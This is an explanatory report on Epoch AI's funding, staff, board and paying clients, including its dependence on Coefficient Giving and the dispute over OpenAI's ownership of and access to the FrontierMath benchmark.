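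Tallinn is harder to classify because he gives so widely. In 2024 he gave $300,000 to Our World in Data and $400,000 for the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford, and in 2026 he gave $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies. None of these is an EA organisation. But he has also funded the movement directly for years. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records $675,000 from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the latter's records, he gave $117,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism in its 2025 funding round. In 2026 he gave $646,000 to the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, more than six times his gift to Epoch that year. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore both count as inside the movement, although his interests extend beyond it.

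Carl Shulman was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and has advised Open Philanthropy. Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund, an EA grantmaker that collapsed in 2022, before he joined OpenAI. His gift to Epoch was probably not his own money either. He made it as a "regrantor" for Manifund, which gives each regrantor a budget and wide freedom to choose projects, in his case in AI safety. Manifund had received $90,000 from Tallinn in 2024.

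Girish Sastry's and Likith Govindaiah's ties to effective altruism are less certain. Sastry worked on AI policy at OpenAI and wrote a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance with several co-authors, including Epoch co-founder Lennart Heim. This places him close to Epoch's professional circle but doesn't show that he is an effective altruist. The only information Epoch lists about Govindaiah is a $400,000 gift through a donor-advised fund, which isn't enough to establish a connection to the movement.

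MATS's *Janika Schmitt*, a profile of a programme officer at Sentinel Bio, describes Sentinel Bio as a philanthropic fund that works on the governance of biotechnology. It is hard to classify because it is not clear whose money it directs. At least some of the money belongs to others, since Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant* mentions that the fund advised an unnamed "external donor" to give $1,076,000 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

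Sentinel Bio's field, biosecurity, offers weak evidence about where its money comes from. Open Philanthropy commissioned an analysis, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, and in the discussion below it the author guessed that EA supplied over 80% of philanthropic money for the most catastrophic biological risks. The author was "not hugely confident" in that figure, and an average for the field doesn't show who funds Sentinel Bio. The fund probably has EA money behind it, but it belongs among the uncertain donors.

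Sentinel Bio also resembles a client in some ways. The report it funded was "commissioned by Sentinel Bio", according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, although Epoch called the money a grant to collect data and make it public, and kept ownership of the dataset. The report covers 1,196 models, only 3.2% of which had any documented safeguards. Epoch left the details of those safeguards out of the public version but offered them to researchers with a legitimate interest.

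Schmidt Sciences is the clearest donor from outside effective altruism (EA). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded it in 2024 to support high-risk research in five areas, including AI and advanced computing, according to *Event Recap* (2026) by TDAI, a data institute at Ohio State University. TDAI wrote the recap after a seminar where the university presented Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving together as funders of AI research. Presenting them together shows that they have interests in common, but it does not make Schmidt Sciences an EA funder.

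About $49.4 million of the $50.1 million on Epoch's list therefore came from donors inside effective altruism or closely tied to it. Sastry, Govindaiah and Sentinel Bio gave the remaining $665,000. Even if all three are outsiders, their gifts make up only 1.3% of the total, not counting the unpublished Schmidt gift.

### The attempt to find other donors

In early 2025, in its report on the previous year, Epoch AI wrote that it hoped for new funders who could help "diversify our support base" and bring more varied feedback. It planned to approach industry, governments and private foundations. It sought $10 million over two years and expected to have 27 full-time employees by the end of 2025 if the fundraising went well.

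An earlier appeal, in Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, set a target of $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023. Open Philanthropy alone exceeded that target with a grant in April 2023.

In April 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) again gave most of the target in one grant, this time $8.5 million, or 85%. The gifts from Tallinn, Govindaiah and Aschenbrenner are dated January 2025, so they were probably under discussion before Epoch published its appeal. Since January 2025, Coefficient Giving has given $34.6 million, which is 98% of the published amounts. Other donors have given $831,000, plus an unpublished amount from Schmidt Sciences.

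Epoch had 21 full-time staff at the end of 2025. In January 2026 it asked for another $3 million to carry out a more ambitious version of its plans, and said it could use a further $10 million well. It also invited donors to sponsor specific studies of about three months each, on subjects such as the falling cost of running AI models. Coefficient Giving's grants that year were twice the combined $13 million.

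Having a large and reliable funder may have put other donors off, because someone who wants a donation to make a difference has little reason to support an organisation whose costs another donor will probably cover. One of Aschenbrenner's reservations in 2025 was that Epoch had other funding, though none of it was for the benchmark pilot. Most of the other gifts since then have also been for particular projects. Sastry paid for robotics research, Sentinel Bio for biological data and Schmidt Sciences for a mathematics pilot. Only the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave general support.

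Outside the effective altruism movement, Epoch has had more success finding paying clients, including AI companies and governments, than finding donors. It became more dependent on Coefficient Giving for donations after it set out to diversify its funding.

### Whether one dominant funder is a problem

Epoch has reason to worry about its independence because 96% of its donations come from Coefficient Giving, which could end most of Epoch's work by declining to renew its grants. Coefficient Giving could also have some influence without asking for anything, because researchers who know where the next grant must come from may avoid a subject or soften a conclusion. An outsider would find that hard to detect. The funder's plans or finances could also change. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed, it left many EA projects without money it had promised them.

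Other funders in the same circle take this problem seriously. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes matching pledges, in which a donor promises to add to whatever a grantee raises elsewhere, for example two dollars for each outside dollar, up to a limit. One stated goal is to increase the "independence" of grantees. Matching gives them an incentive to look for other money, which an ordinary grant from a dominant funder does not.

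But steady money from one donor can also protect a research group's independence. About 92% of Coefficient Giving's money for Epoch was general support, so Epoch did not need the donor's approval for each study. It could publish its databases for free and study questions that no client would pay for. The most likely alternative sources of large sums are AI companies, whose models Epoch tests, and relying on them would create a more direct conflict of interest. When Epoch chooses partners, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence" over anything it can publish, and it can insist on this more easily if it does not need their money.

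The latest grant, of $22.7 million, would last Epoch about four and a half years at its 2025 rate of spending. But Epoch's spending rose by 70% in 2025, and if it kept growing at that pace, the grant would cover only about 16 months from the start of 2027.

On balance, general support protects Epoch well against interference in a particular study, but much less well against pressure when a grant comes up for renewal. When former staff founded the company Mechanize, critics in the AI safety community argued about what Epoch owed its donors. Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch well after that dispute, which is some evidence that it tolerates controversy. This one case does not show how it would respond to research that contradicted its own views.

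Coefficient Giving uses the results of that research. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its work on AI governance and policy, told Epoch in a survey for the 2025 impact report that the funder's grantmaking strategy depends heavily on estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. His team was updating its analysis of those estimates, and Epoch's reports were "a frequent source of parameter value estimates". One parameter might be the yearly growth in training compute. If that growth is faster, a model reaches a given level of compute sooner, and the funder may spend more money earlier or favour projects that produce results quickly.

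This gives Coefficient Giving a good reason to want accurate numbers from Epoch, even unwelcome ones, since a flattering estimate would mislead its own staff. It also means the two organisations cannot fully check each other. If Epoch overestimated the growth of compute and Coefficient Giving used that figure, their forecasts would agree because both contained the same mistake.

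## Who has worked at and governed Epoch

Nearly all of Epoch's donations come from inside effective altruism, but its staff have more varied backgrounds. Recent recruits include a mathematician with a Princeton doctorate and a former trader. Only three of the seven founders still work there. The board has much closer ties to the movement. All four directors have worked for Open Philanthropy or Rethink Priorities, which helped Epoch start as its donor and sponsor respectively.

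### Staff numbers

Epoch has published a staff figure for most years, but the figures cover different groups of people:

| Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 7 | Founders |
| Early 2023 | 13 | All staff, whose hours added up to nine full-time jobs |
| 2024 | 10 | New hires during the year |
| End of 2025 | 21 | Full-time staff only |
| 2026, team page | 22 or 23 | Everyone on the staff list |
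| 2026, job site | 30 | "Total Employees" |

Several of the 13 people Epoch AI counted in early 2023 must have been part-time. This is consistent with 2022, when four of the founders still had jobs or were doing doctorates elsewhere.

Epoch AI reported ten new hires for 2024, labeled "+77% from 2023". The percentage probably refers to growth in total staff, since ten is 77% of 13. It can't refer to growth in hires, because Epoch would then have hired between five and six people in 2023. Epoch probably had 13 staff at both the beginning and end of 2023, and up to 23 at the end of 2024. With 23 staff, it would have had more than half of the 39 that Rethink Priorities counted at the end of 2024 across all ten projects it sponsored, which is believable because Epoch accounted for nearly half of the spending.

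The team seems to have stopped growing in 2025. By June, four people had left to found the company Mechanize, and Epoch AI ended the year with 21 full-time employees instead of the 27 it had hoped for.

The 2026 staff figures are harder to establish. Epoch AI's undated team page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, lists 22 staff in one version and 23 in another. Only three names differ, so the versions are probably snapshots taken a few months apart.

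Epoch AI's profile on the job site Built In gives its size as 30 people. Hiring is more likely to explain this figure than a count of everyone on the longer version of the team page, which also comes to 30 but includes five advisers and two directors who are not employees. Seven people on neither staff list have their own staff pages or appear as researchers in Epoch's newsletter, and adding them to the 23 makes 30 if nobody left. At least one of the seven is still a student and may work part-time. About 30 people is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026, though not a firm one.

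Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that Epoch was "still growing". In the same issue, they described a test of whether AI could do the staff's work. Researcher Kelly Hong and head of benchmarks Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, along with roughly the information a new employee would get. No model reliably met Epoch's standards.

The mix of jobs has changed too. In 2022 Epoch's founders were six researchers and a software developer. The longer 2026 list has nine researchers, nine people in engineering, design and web development, four in operations, and Sevilla. Organisations usually recruit web staff from the technology industry, whatever their founders believed.

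### Where the founders went

Sevilla, Anson Ho and Eduardo Infante-Roldán are the founders who stayed. Both versions of the team page list Sevilla as executive director, and he is now chief executive. Infante-Roldán, who goes by Edu Roldán, maintains the website and helps researchers with programming, according to Epoch AI's *Edu Roldán*. Ho is now a senior researcher. Epoch AI's *Anson Ho* lists an October 2026 report, written with Cheryl Wu, on how Chinese AI companies make money. Ho and Wu estimated that the six leading firms together earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

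Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* describes Marius Hobbhahn as a research fellow who built models of when advanced AI would arrive. Less than two years after co-founding Epoch, Hobbhahn left to create Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo also became a client of Rethink Priorities in 2023, so Hobbhahn kept the same sponsor.

Tamay Besiroglu stayed longer, as associate director, and co-authored GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, in March 2025. By 5 June, when Epoch published Sevilla's account of the organisation, Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize. The start-up produces data for training AI to do people's work.

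Neither version of the team page includes Pablo Villalobos or Lennart Heim, so they had also left the staff by 2026. Villalobos, Sevilla's first recruit, had been a staff researcher. Heim continued to work on AI governance and co-wrote the 2024 paper with Girish Sastry, who later donated to Epoch.

The founders' careers later diverged. Hobbhahn went to work on the dangers of AI, and Besiroglu on using it to automate jobs. Both had spent years on the same forecasts, so their interest in when advanced AI would arrive evidently did not commit either of them to the AI safety community's view of what to do about it.

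### Later recruits

Two of the most important later recruits came from Rethink Priorities. María de la Lama was an associate on its Special Projects team, according to a notice Rethink Priorities posted on the main effective altruism website. At Epoch, de la Lama became head of operations and then chief operating officer. Epoch AI's profile *María de la Lama* mentions a background in philosophy, communications and nonprofit operations, but does not name Rethink Priorities.

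Ben Cottier, a senior researcher, leads Epoch's work on AI data centres, which by September 2026 covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Cottier's official Epoch AI biography, *Ben Cottier*, mentions an earlier job as a software engineer and a master's degree in AI from Edinburgh. Cottier's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Ben Cottier*, adds a research fellowship on Rethink Priorities' AI governance team. Classifying Epoch's staff by their official biographies alone would therefore put Cottier outside the movement. Leaving an old job out of a four-sentence biography is unremarkable, but it means that such biographies understate ties to effective altruism.

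Biographies of more recent recruits show a wider range of backgrounds. Epoch AI's pages *Michelle Campeau*, *Tara Abrishami*, *Aiden Ament* and *Matt Soens* mention no connection to effective altruism. Campeau, who reviews benchmarks, was a trader at Jane Street and has a background in applied mathematics and an MBA from Stanford. Abrishami has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and held research posts at Stanford and Hamburg. Ament studied mathematics and computer science and built security tools for a small start-up. Soens, who works in operations, came from real estate and carbon emissions data start-ups.

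Jaeho Lee's connection to effective altruism is less clear. According to Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, Lee is studying at Brown University and previously worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and Andon Labs. Many effective altruists are interested in forecasting, but so are many other people, and having worked at either organisation doesn't show that someone came through the movement.

Of these seven later recruits, two came from an EA organisation, four came from elsewhere, and one case is unclear. Three of the four from elsewhere trained in mathematics. None of the seven came from economics or journalism, though de la Lama's background in communications is close to journalism.

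Seven people are too few to give a reliable share for a staff of about 30. Newcomers are also overrepresented among them, since none of the four outsiders appears on either 2026 staff list. The team page gives only a name and title for most of the senior staff, including Burnham and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's Insights Team (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

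It is also unclear how Yafah Edelman, the chief strategy officer, came to Epoch, because Epoch AI's *Yafah Edelman* describes only Edelman's current work. MATS's *Yafah Edelman* places Edelman in the Epoch AI stream of MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research. Epoch therefore takes part in training for the AI safety community, whether or not Edelman came from that community.

The evidence supports, at most, a change over time in where Epoch's people come from. Its founders, its head of operations and at least one leading researcher came through a small circle, but more recently Epoch has hired people whose careers have no visible link to it.

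Epoch's job advertisements also spread beyond effective altruism sites. Epoch advertised its first jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 and was still advertising there in December 2024. The website of the New Zealand effective altruism community also carried *EOI*, a call for people interested in becoming Epoch's data lead. By 2026, Epoch's *Researcher / Senior Researcher* advertisement was on Built In, which serves the technology industry in general.

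*Join us in understanding the path of AI*, Epoch AI's careers page, lists a job for an engineer who can keep AI models from escaping the environments in which Epoch tests them, which would suit someone from AI safety. It also lists jobs for a head of design and for a video producer to make short films for TikTok and Instagram. An effective altruist forum is not an obvious place to look for either of them. But an advertisement shows only whom an employer can reach, and someone who reads about a job on Built In may also be an effective altruist.

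### The board

While Rethink Priorities sponsored Epoch, it had the final say over Epoch's money. Epoch got its own board when it became independent in early 2025. In January 2026, Epoch named four directors: Sevilla, de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors have much of the power that owners and directors share in a company. In Delaware, where Epoch incorporated, directors manage a corporation or oversee its management unless its founding document sets different rules. They normally appoint the chief executive, set the chief executive's salary, approve the budget and decide whether to accept a large grant with conditions. They can also dismiss the chief executive. If a nonprofit has no voting members, its directors usually choose new directors too, so the first board can shape the organisation for many years.

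Davidson and Cotra both became well known at Open Philanthropy, where they wrote the two forecasting models that Ho explained for other researchers in 2022. Davidson also advised Epoch from the start, and Epoch described Davidson as "from Open Philanthropy" in its 2022 announcement. Davidson is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation that works on AI.

De la Lama's tie is to Rethink Priorities. Sevilla received money from Open Philanthropy to work on AI forecasting before Epoch existed, then spent more than two years on Rethink Priorities' payroll. No board member came from a university, a statistical agency, a newspaper or any other place where people use Epoch's data.

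Because Sevilla and de la Lama are also executives, only half the board is independent of management. If each director has one vote, neither the two executives nor the other two directors, Davidson and Cotra, can outvote the other pair. But a chief executive would normally stay out of a decision about their own pay or position, which would leave Davidson and Cotra with two of the three remaining votes. Davidson and Cotra, who both became known for their work at Epoch's largest donor, would therefore probably decide whether Epoch replaced Sevilla.

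The makeup of Epoch's board is stronger evidence of a continuing tie to effective altruism than a junior researcher's earlier job. Cottier's fellowship at Rethink Priorities shows where Epoch once found a capable researcher. Directors have power over the whole organisation for as long as they serve, while a researcher can leave or lose interest in the movement without affecting how Epoch is run. Epoch also didn't need this board until it was leaving its sponsor, and it could then have looked for directors anywhere.

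There are innocent reasons for the choice. New nonprofits usually recruit directors whom the founders already know and trust, and few people understood Epoch's subject as well as Davidson and Cotra did. A director who used to work for a donor does not necessarily represent it, and all directors have a legal duty to act in Epoch's interest. The risk of a conflict of interest would be greater if a director worked for Coefficient Giving while it was considering a grant to Epoch. The usual remedy is for the director to take no part in the decision.

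Epoch's advisers are a more varied group, but they have no vote. Neil Thompson of MIT has been an adviser since 2022. The team page also lists Virginia Blanton; Nitarshan Rajkumar; Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

Both 2026 versions of the team page list the same four directors that Epoch named in January. De la Lama's promotion to chief operating officer did not change the balance between executives and outsiders. Epoch could loosen this tie more easily than its dependence on Coefficient Giving, because adding one or two directors from outside the movement would take little effort, whereas a new donor would have to replace tens of millions of dollars.

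## Companies and governments that pay Epoch for work

Epoch's clients pay it for research, evaluation or advice. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the British government. Few of its clients have ties to effective altruism, though most of its donors and all its directors do.

A donor who gives general support funds whatever Epoch chooses to study and normally receives no more than the public does. A client pays for a particular piece of work, under a contract that settles who owns the result and who may see it. The distinction is not always clear. For Sentinel Bio's grant, for example, Epoch AI also delivered a short private report. FrontierMath: Open Problems has had both kinds of backer. Schmidt Sciences gave a grant for the benchmark's pilot, and OpenAI later paid for the software that checks answers.

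### The clients

Epoch AI publishes a list of its clients, though it may leave out work worth less than $30,000:

| Type | Client | Years | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI | 2024–2026 | Creating FrontierMath, auditing its data, and the answer checker for Open Problems |
| | Google DeepMind | 2024–2026 | Joint report, model evaluations, and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" |
| | xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
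| | Anthropic | 2024 | Small pilot for a new benchmark |
| Investors | Bridgewater's AIA Labs | 2025–2026 | Consultations |
| | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | 2025 | Research on trends in reinforcement learning |
| Public bodies | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2024–2025 | Consultations |
| | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), UK | 2025 | Short analysis of chip generations |
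| | EU AI Office | 2026 | Technical consultations |
| Others | EPRI, an energy research institute | 2024–2025 | Joint report on power for AI training |
| | AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of AI | 2024–2025 | Joint report on the cost of AI development, and a study of AI applications |
| | METR, which tests what AI models can do | 2025 | Building a software engineering benchmark |
| | Blitzy, an AI coding company | 2025 | Software engineering evaluations |

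Of these 13 clients, only METR clearly belongs to the AI safety community. Eight of the 17 engagements are with the four big AI developers, whose models Epoch also tests and compares in public.

The list probably covers most of the larger contracts. Epoch AI counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, and 12 entries on the list include that year. Epoch AI also reported advising the EU AI Office in 2025, but the list dates that work to 2026. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre is missing from the list, although Epoch AI reported contributing to consultations for it in 2024. That work may have been unpaid or too small to list.

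Epoch AI's introduction for journalists, *For press*, names four "collaborators" but no donors. The four are the UK science department, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and EPRI, and all have paid for Epoch's work.

### Power for AI training

EPRI commissioned a forecast of how much electricity AI will need. Utilities have to plan for this demand years ahead, because developers have usually trained a leading model at a single site. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch, puts the largest training runs of the time at 100 to 150 megawatts (MW). xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 in a Memphis data centre with a peak capacity of about 150 MW, roughly seven times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier.

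Epoch started from the growth in training compute and allowed for two things that hold power down. More efficient hardware does more calculations with the same energy, and a longer training run spreads the calculations over more days:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Training compute had grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. The forecast assumed that efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year and that runs would get 10–20% longer. Values near the middle of those ranges give:

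4.2 ÷ (1.40 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6 times a year

Epoch AI estimated that the power used by the largest runs would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, reaching between 4 and 16 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. A simple calculation roughly matches this. If a run needs 120 MW in mid-2025, four and a half years of growth would raise that to 4.2 GW at the lower rate and 14.5 GW at the higher one. EPRI expected that all AI data centres in the United States together could grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW over the same period.

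The least certain step concerns the length of training runs. Runs had been getting 26–50% longer each year, but many already took more than 100 days, and Epoch expected developers to avoid much longer ones because the field moves so fast. Developers could compensate with bigger clusters, which would make power demand grow faster than before. They could also accept slower growth in compute, so Epoch used the historical growth in power demand, 2.2 times a year, as the bottom of its range. It did not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much power.

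### AI in 2030

Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report on what would happen if AI kept growing at current rates until the end of the decade. Epoch extended recent trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and looked for anything that might break them. It then extended trends in benchmark scores for software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. For this forecast, Epoch assumed that once larger models begin to do better at a task, even larger ones will keep improving at it.

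Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that if training compute keeps growing by a factor of four to five each year, the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, on clusters costing more than $100 billion. That rate multiplies compute at least a thousandfold in five years. Epoch found no obstacle likely to stop this growth before 2030. It thought the most plausible causes of a break in the trend were nervous investors, tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, and AI taking over much of AI research.

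Its forecasts of what AI would be able to do were more modest. It predicted that by 2030, AI would write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal ones, and answer hard questions about laboratory procedures. Epoch expected such assistants to eventually raise scientists' productivity within tasks by 10–20%. It called these forecasts a minimum because there was no trend to extend for tasks on which AI had not started to improve, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help.

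In mathematics, that minimum was soon far too low. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch's early 2026 announcement of the benchmark, already mentions AI solutions to several previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September, Epoch launched another benchmark, with 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open, according to its *AI in math*.

Google had an interest in the report's conclusions, since it spends heavily on computing and benefits if further spending looks sensible. The report includes a notice that Google DeepMind does not necessarily share its views. Epoch's earlier work is better evidence of independence than this notice. In 2024, Epoch studied limits on power, chips, data and communication speed, and concluded that compute could probably keep growing until 2030. However, the client list dates the joint report to "2024/25", so Google DeepMind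 may already have been a client when Epoch did the earlier study.

Google DeepMind also paid for a method of comparing models tested on different benchmarks. The method uses overlaps between the benchmarks to put all the scores on one scale. Epoch used it to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which anyone can use.

### Advice to governments

Epoch's paid work for governments is harder to judge because much of it is private. The best-described example is a project on trends in computing power for ARIA, which funds ambitious research in Britain. Epoch collected the data, used it to advise ARIA on its strategic questions in a short private report, and then published the data with a brief analysis of successive generations of AI chips.

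*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considered how the EU's AI Act should use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. Sevilla and Lennart Heim, another of Epoch's founders, co-wrote it. It is unclear whether anyone paid Epoch for Sevilla's part.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed threshold covers more models every year. A developer whose largest model took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, would cross it in about 14 months if it quadrupled its compute each year. By then, models that large may be ordinary. As an example of what it will do for governments, Epoch says it might estimate how many developers a threshold affects and point out that the threshold must rise to keep that number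 small.

### How Epoch chooses its clients

Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants. If it charged less, donors would in effect be paying part of the bill for clients that include some of the richest companies in the world. Epoch puts any profit into its mission, mostly into public research, so its clients should be subsidising that research.

Epoch prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, especially governments, and clients it can learn from. EPRI, for example, knew more about electricity than Epoch did. Epoch also prefers work it can publish. It makes exceptions, such as for advice to governments on sensitive subjects, and then looks for a compromise like the one with ARIA.

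When Sevilla explained these rules in June 2025, he listed five questions that Epoch asks about a possible client. The funding page now has a sixth, on editorial independence. An evaluation that xAI commissioned from Epoch gives some idea of how that independence works. *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* praises the model's skill at competition problems but calls some of the charts in xAI's announcement misleading. The criticism is mild, and the evaluation adds that it does not undermine xAI's overall conclusion, but a client with control over the text would probably have removed it.

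Epoch also promises to disclose any sponsorship by AI companies and any access to data that those companies receive in return. It cannot reveal company secrets or upcoming regulation. In June 2025 it was still hesitant to test models before their release, because the developers might demand that it keep the results secret. It has since tested at least one model before release, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and published the scores.

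### How much clients pay

Epoch does not publish its income from clients, but one can estimate it by subtracting the donations it lists from the total it raised:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised from donors and clients | $7.0 million | $10.3 million | $17.3 million |
| Listed donations | $4.2 million | $10.0 million | $14.2 million |
| Remainder | $2.8 million | $0.3 million | $3.1 million |

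The remainder, 18% of the total, includes client fees, small gifts and the undisclosed grant from Schmidt Sciences, so client fees alone must be somewhat lower. The 18% is a calculation, not a figure Epoch has reported. Epoch's tax return for 2025 should give a firmer number for client fees that year, because American charities report fees separately from gifts.

Rounding adds some uncertainty. Epoch reported that the total was 40% higher in 2025 than in 2024, which would make the 2024 figure about $7.4 million. The remainder for the two years combined would then be $3.5 million, or 20%.

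The split between the years is less plausible than the total. Thirteen commissions at consultants' prices are very unlikely to have brought in only $0.3 million in 2025. Clients may have paid in 2024 for much of the work done in 2025. Epoch may also have counted some of the $1.2 million in gifts dated January 2025 as 2024 income, since donors had probably promised them before the end of 2024. Moving all $1.2 million to 2024 would leave about $1.5 million from clients and small donors in each year.

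FrontierMath was probably one of the largest contracts. A reader of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, used Epoch's job advertisements to guess that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. The guess assumed about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI had ordered 300. At the advertised rate of $300 to $1,000 a problem, the mathematicians' fees for 300 problems would be $90,000 to $300,000. Staff costs and Epoch's margin would be extra.

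Client income makes Epoch somewhat less dependent on Coefficient Giving than the donations alone suggest. For 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied 90% of the listed donations but only about 73% of all the money Epoch raised. Its much larger grants in 2026 will have raised that share again unless client income grew too. Clients and small donors would have to contribute about $5.9 million to provide 18% of the 2026 total.

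### The FrontierMath contract

OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath harmed Epoch's reputation out of proportion to its share of Epoch's income. Epoch wanted a mathematics test that was too hard for existing models and could not have been in their training data. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise.

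Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed written permission from OpenAI to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

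More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email each other about the problems or use online editing tools, so that the problems would not leak into training data. According to the LessWrong post, most of them believed that only Epoch would have the questions and answers. Some knew that an AI company was paying, but Epoch had not told them which one.

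Epoch published its paper on the FrontierMath benchmark on 7 November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, Epoch added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. Later that day, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported that it had scored 25.2% on the benchmark. The previous best was 2%, according to The Decoder.

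### The dispute

The LessWrong post brought these arrangements to wider attention in January. The Epoch contractor who wrote it under the name meemi objected that mathematicians had worked on the benchmark without knowing who was paying or who would see it. Fortune (2025) covered the complaint on 21 January.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised under the post. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder, and that Epoch should have signed only if it could be open with the mathematicians. In its official statement, Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell them an unnamed AI company was the sponsor, and that it could have told all of them this from the beginning. In June Sevilla admitted that Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

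Some of the mathematicians were worried about the risks of AI and might have refused to work for OpenAI. Others might have wanted more money. Meemi pointed out that many people will accept lower pay from a nonprofit funded mostly by Open Philanthropy than for a project commissioned by OpenAI. If that happened here, a reputation that Epoch had built with EA money helped OpenAI get its problems more cheaply.

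Nobody knows how many contributors would have turned the work down. One mathematician wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* that they had guessed early on that OpenAI was the sponsor. They drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it, and later felt that staying was right.

Critics also doubted o3's score. OpenAI had the solutions and could have trained the model on them, and Epoch had only OpenAI's verbal promise not to. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had done so. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce quotes McAleese as writing that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing the final version of the model.

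Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed the score but could not vouch for it until Epoch tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Besiroglu's apology had suggested that such a "holdout" set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it.

A company can benefit from having a benchmark without training on it. If its researchers have the problems, they can test, say, 20 versions of a training method, keep the best and repeat the process the next week. If only Epoch has the problems, the researchers get a single score for each finished model, which helps them much less in deciding what to try next. For people who feared rapid progress in AI, this was the most serious objection, because their own work might have sped up that progress.

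The effect was probably small for o3. Work on the dataset began only around September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to use it before December. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians itself without losing much time. This defence is weaker for later models, which OpenAI developed when it already had the problems.

The 25% score also sounded more impressive than it was, because about a quarter of the problems were at the level of mathematical olympiads, the hardest competitions for school pupils. The leading mathematicians who had called FrontierMath exceptionally difficult were talking about its hardest problems.

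Some people thought the critics went too far. Rute (2025), in *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among users of the proof checker Lean, agreed that Epoch had made "a huge mistake" but pointed out that earlier benchmarks had been no better protected. Many were public, so any company could train on them. That is a good answer to doubts about o3's score, but not to the complaint about consent, because people who contribute to a public benchmark know that AI companies will see it.

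In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and found that it scored lower than OpenAI had originally stated, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The model and test conditions may have differed from those in December, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating then, but it does show why a developer's own score needs an independent check.

### New rules and a harder test

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work, and to publish the same information. In June it also promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

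These promises came too late for Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. Epoch completed it in 2025, and most of the problems came from, or were improved at, a symposium where a panel of experts tested them. OpenAI also owns Tier 4, but Epoch withholds more of it than of the original set, now called Tiers 1–3. Two of the Tier 4 problems are public. OpenAI has 28 of the other 48 with their solutions, and Epoch keeps the questions and answers for the remaining 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all the questions and lacks only some of the solutions.

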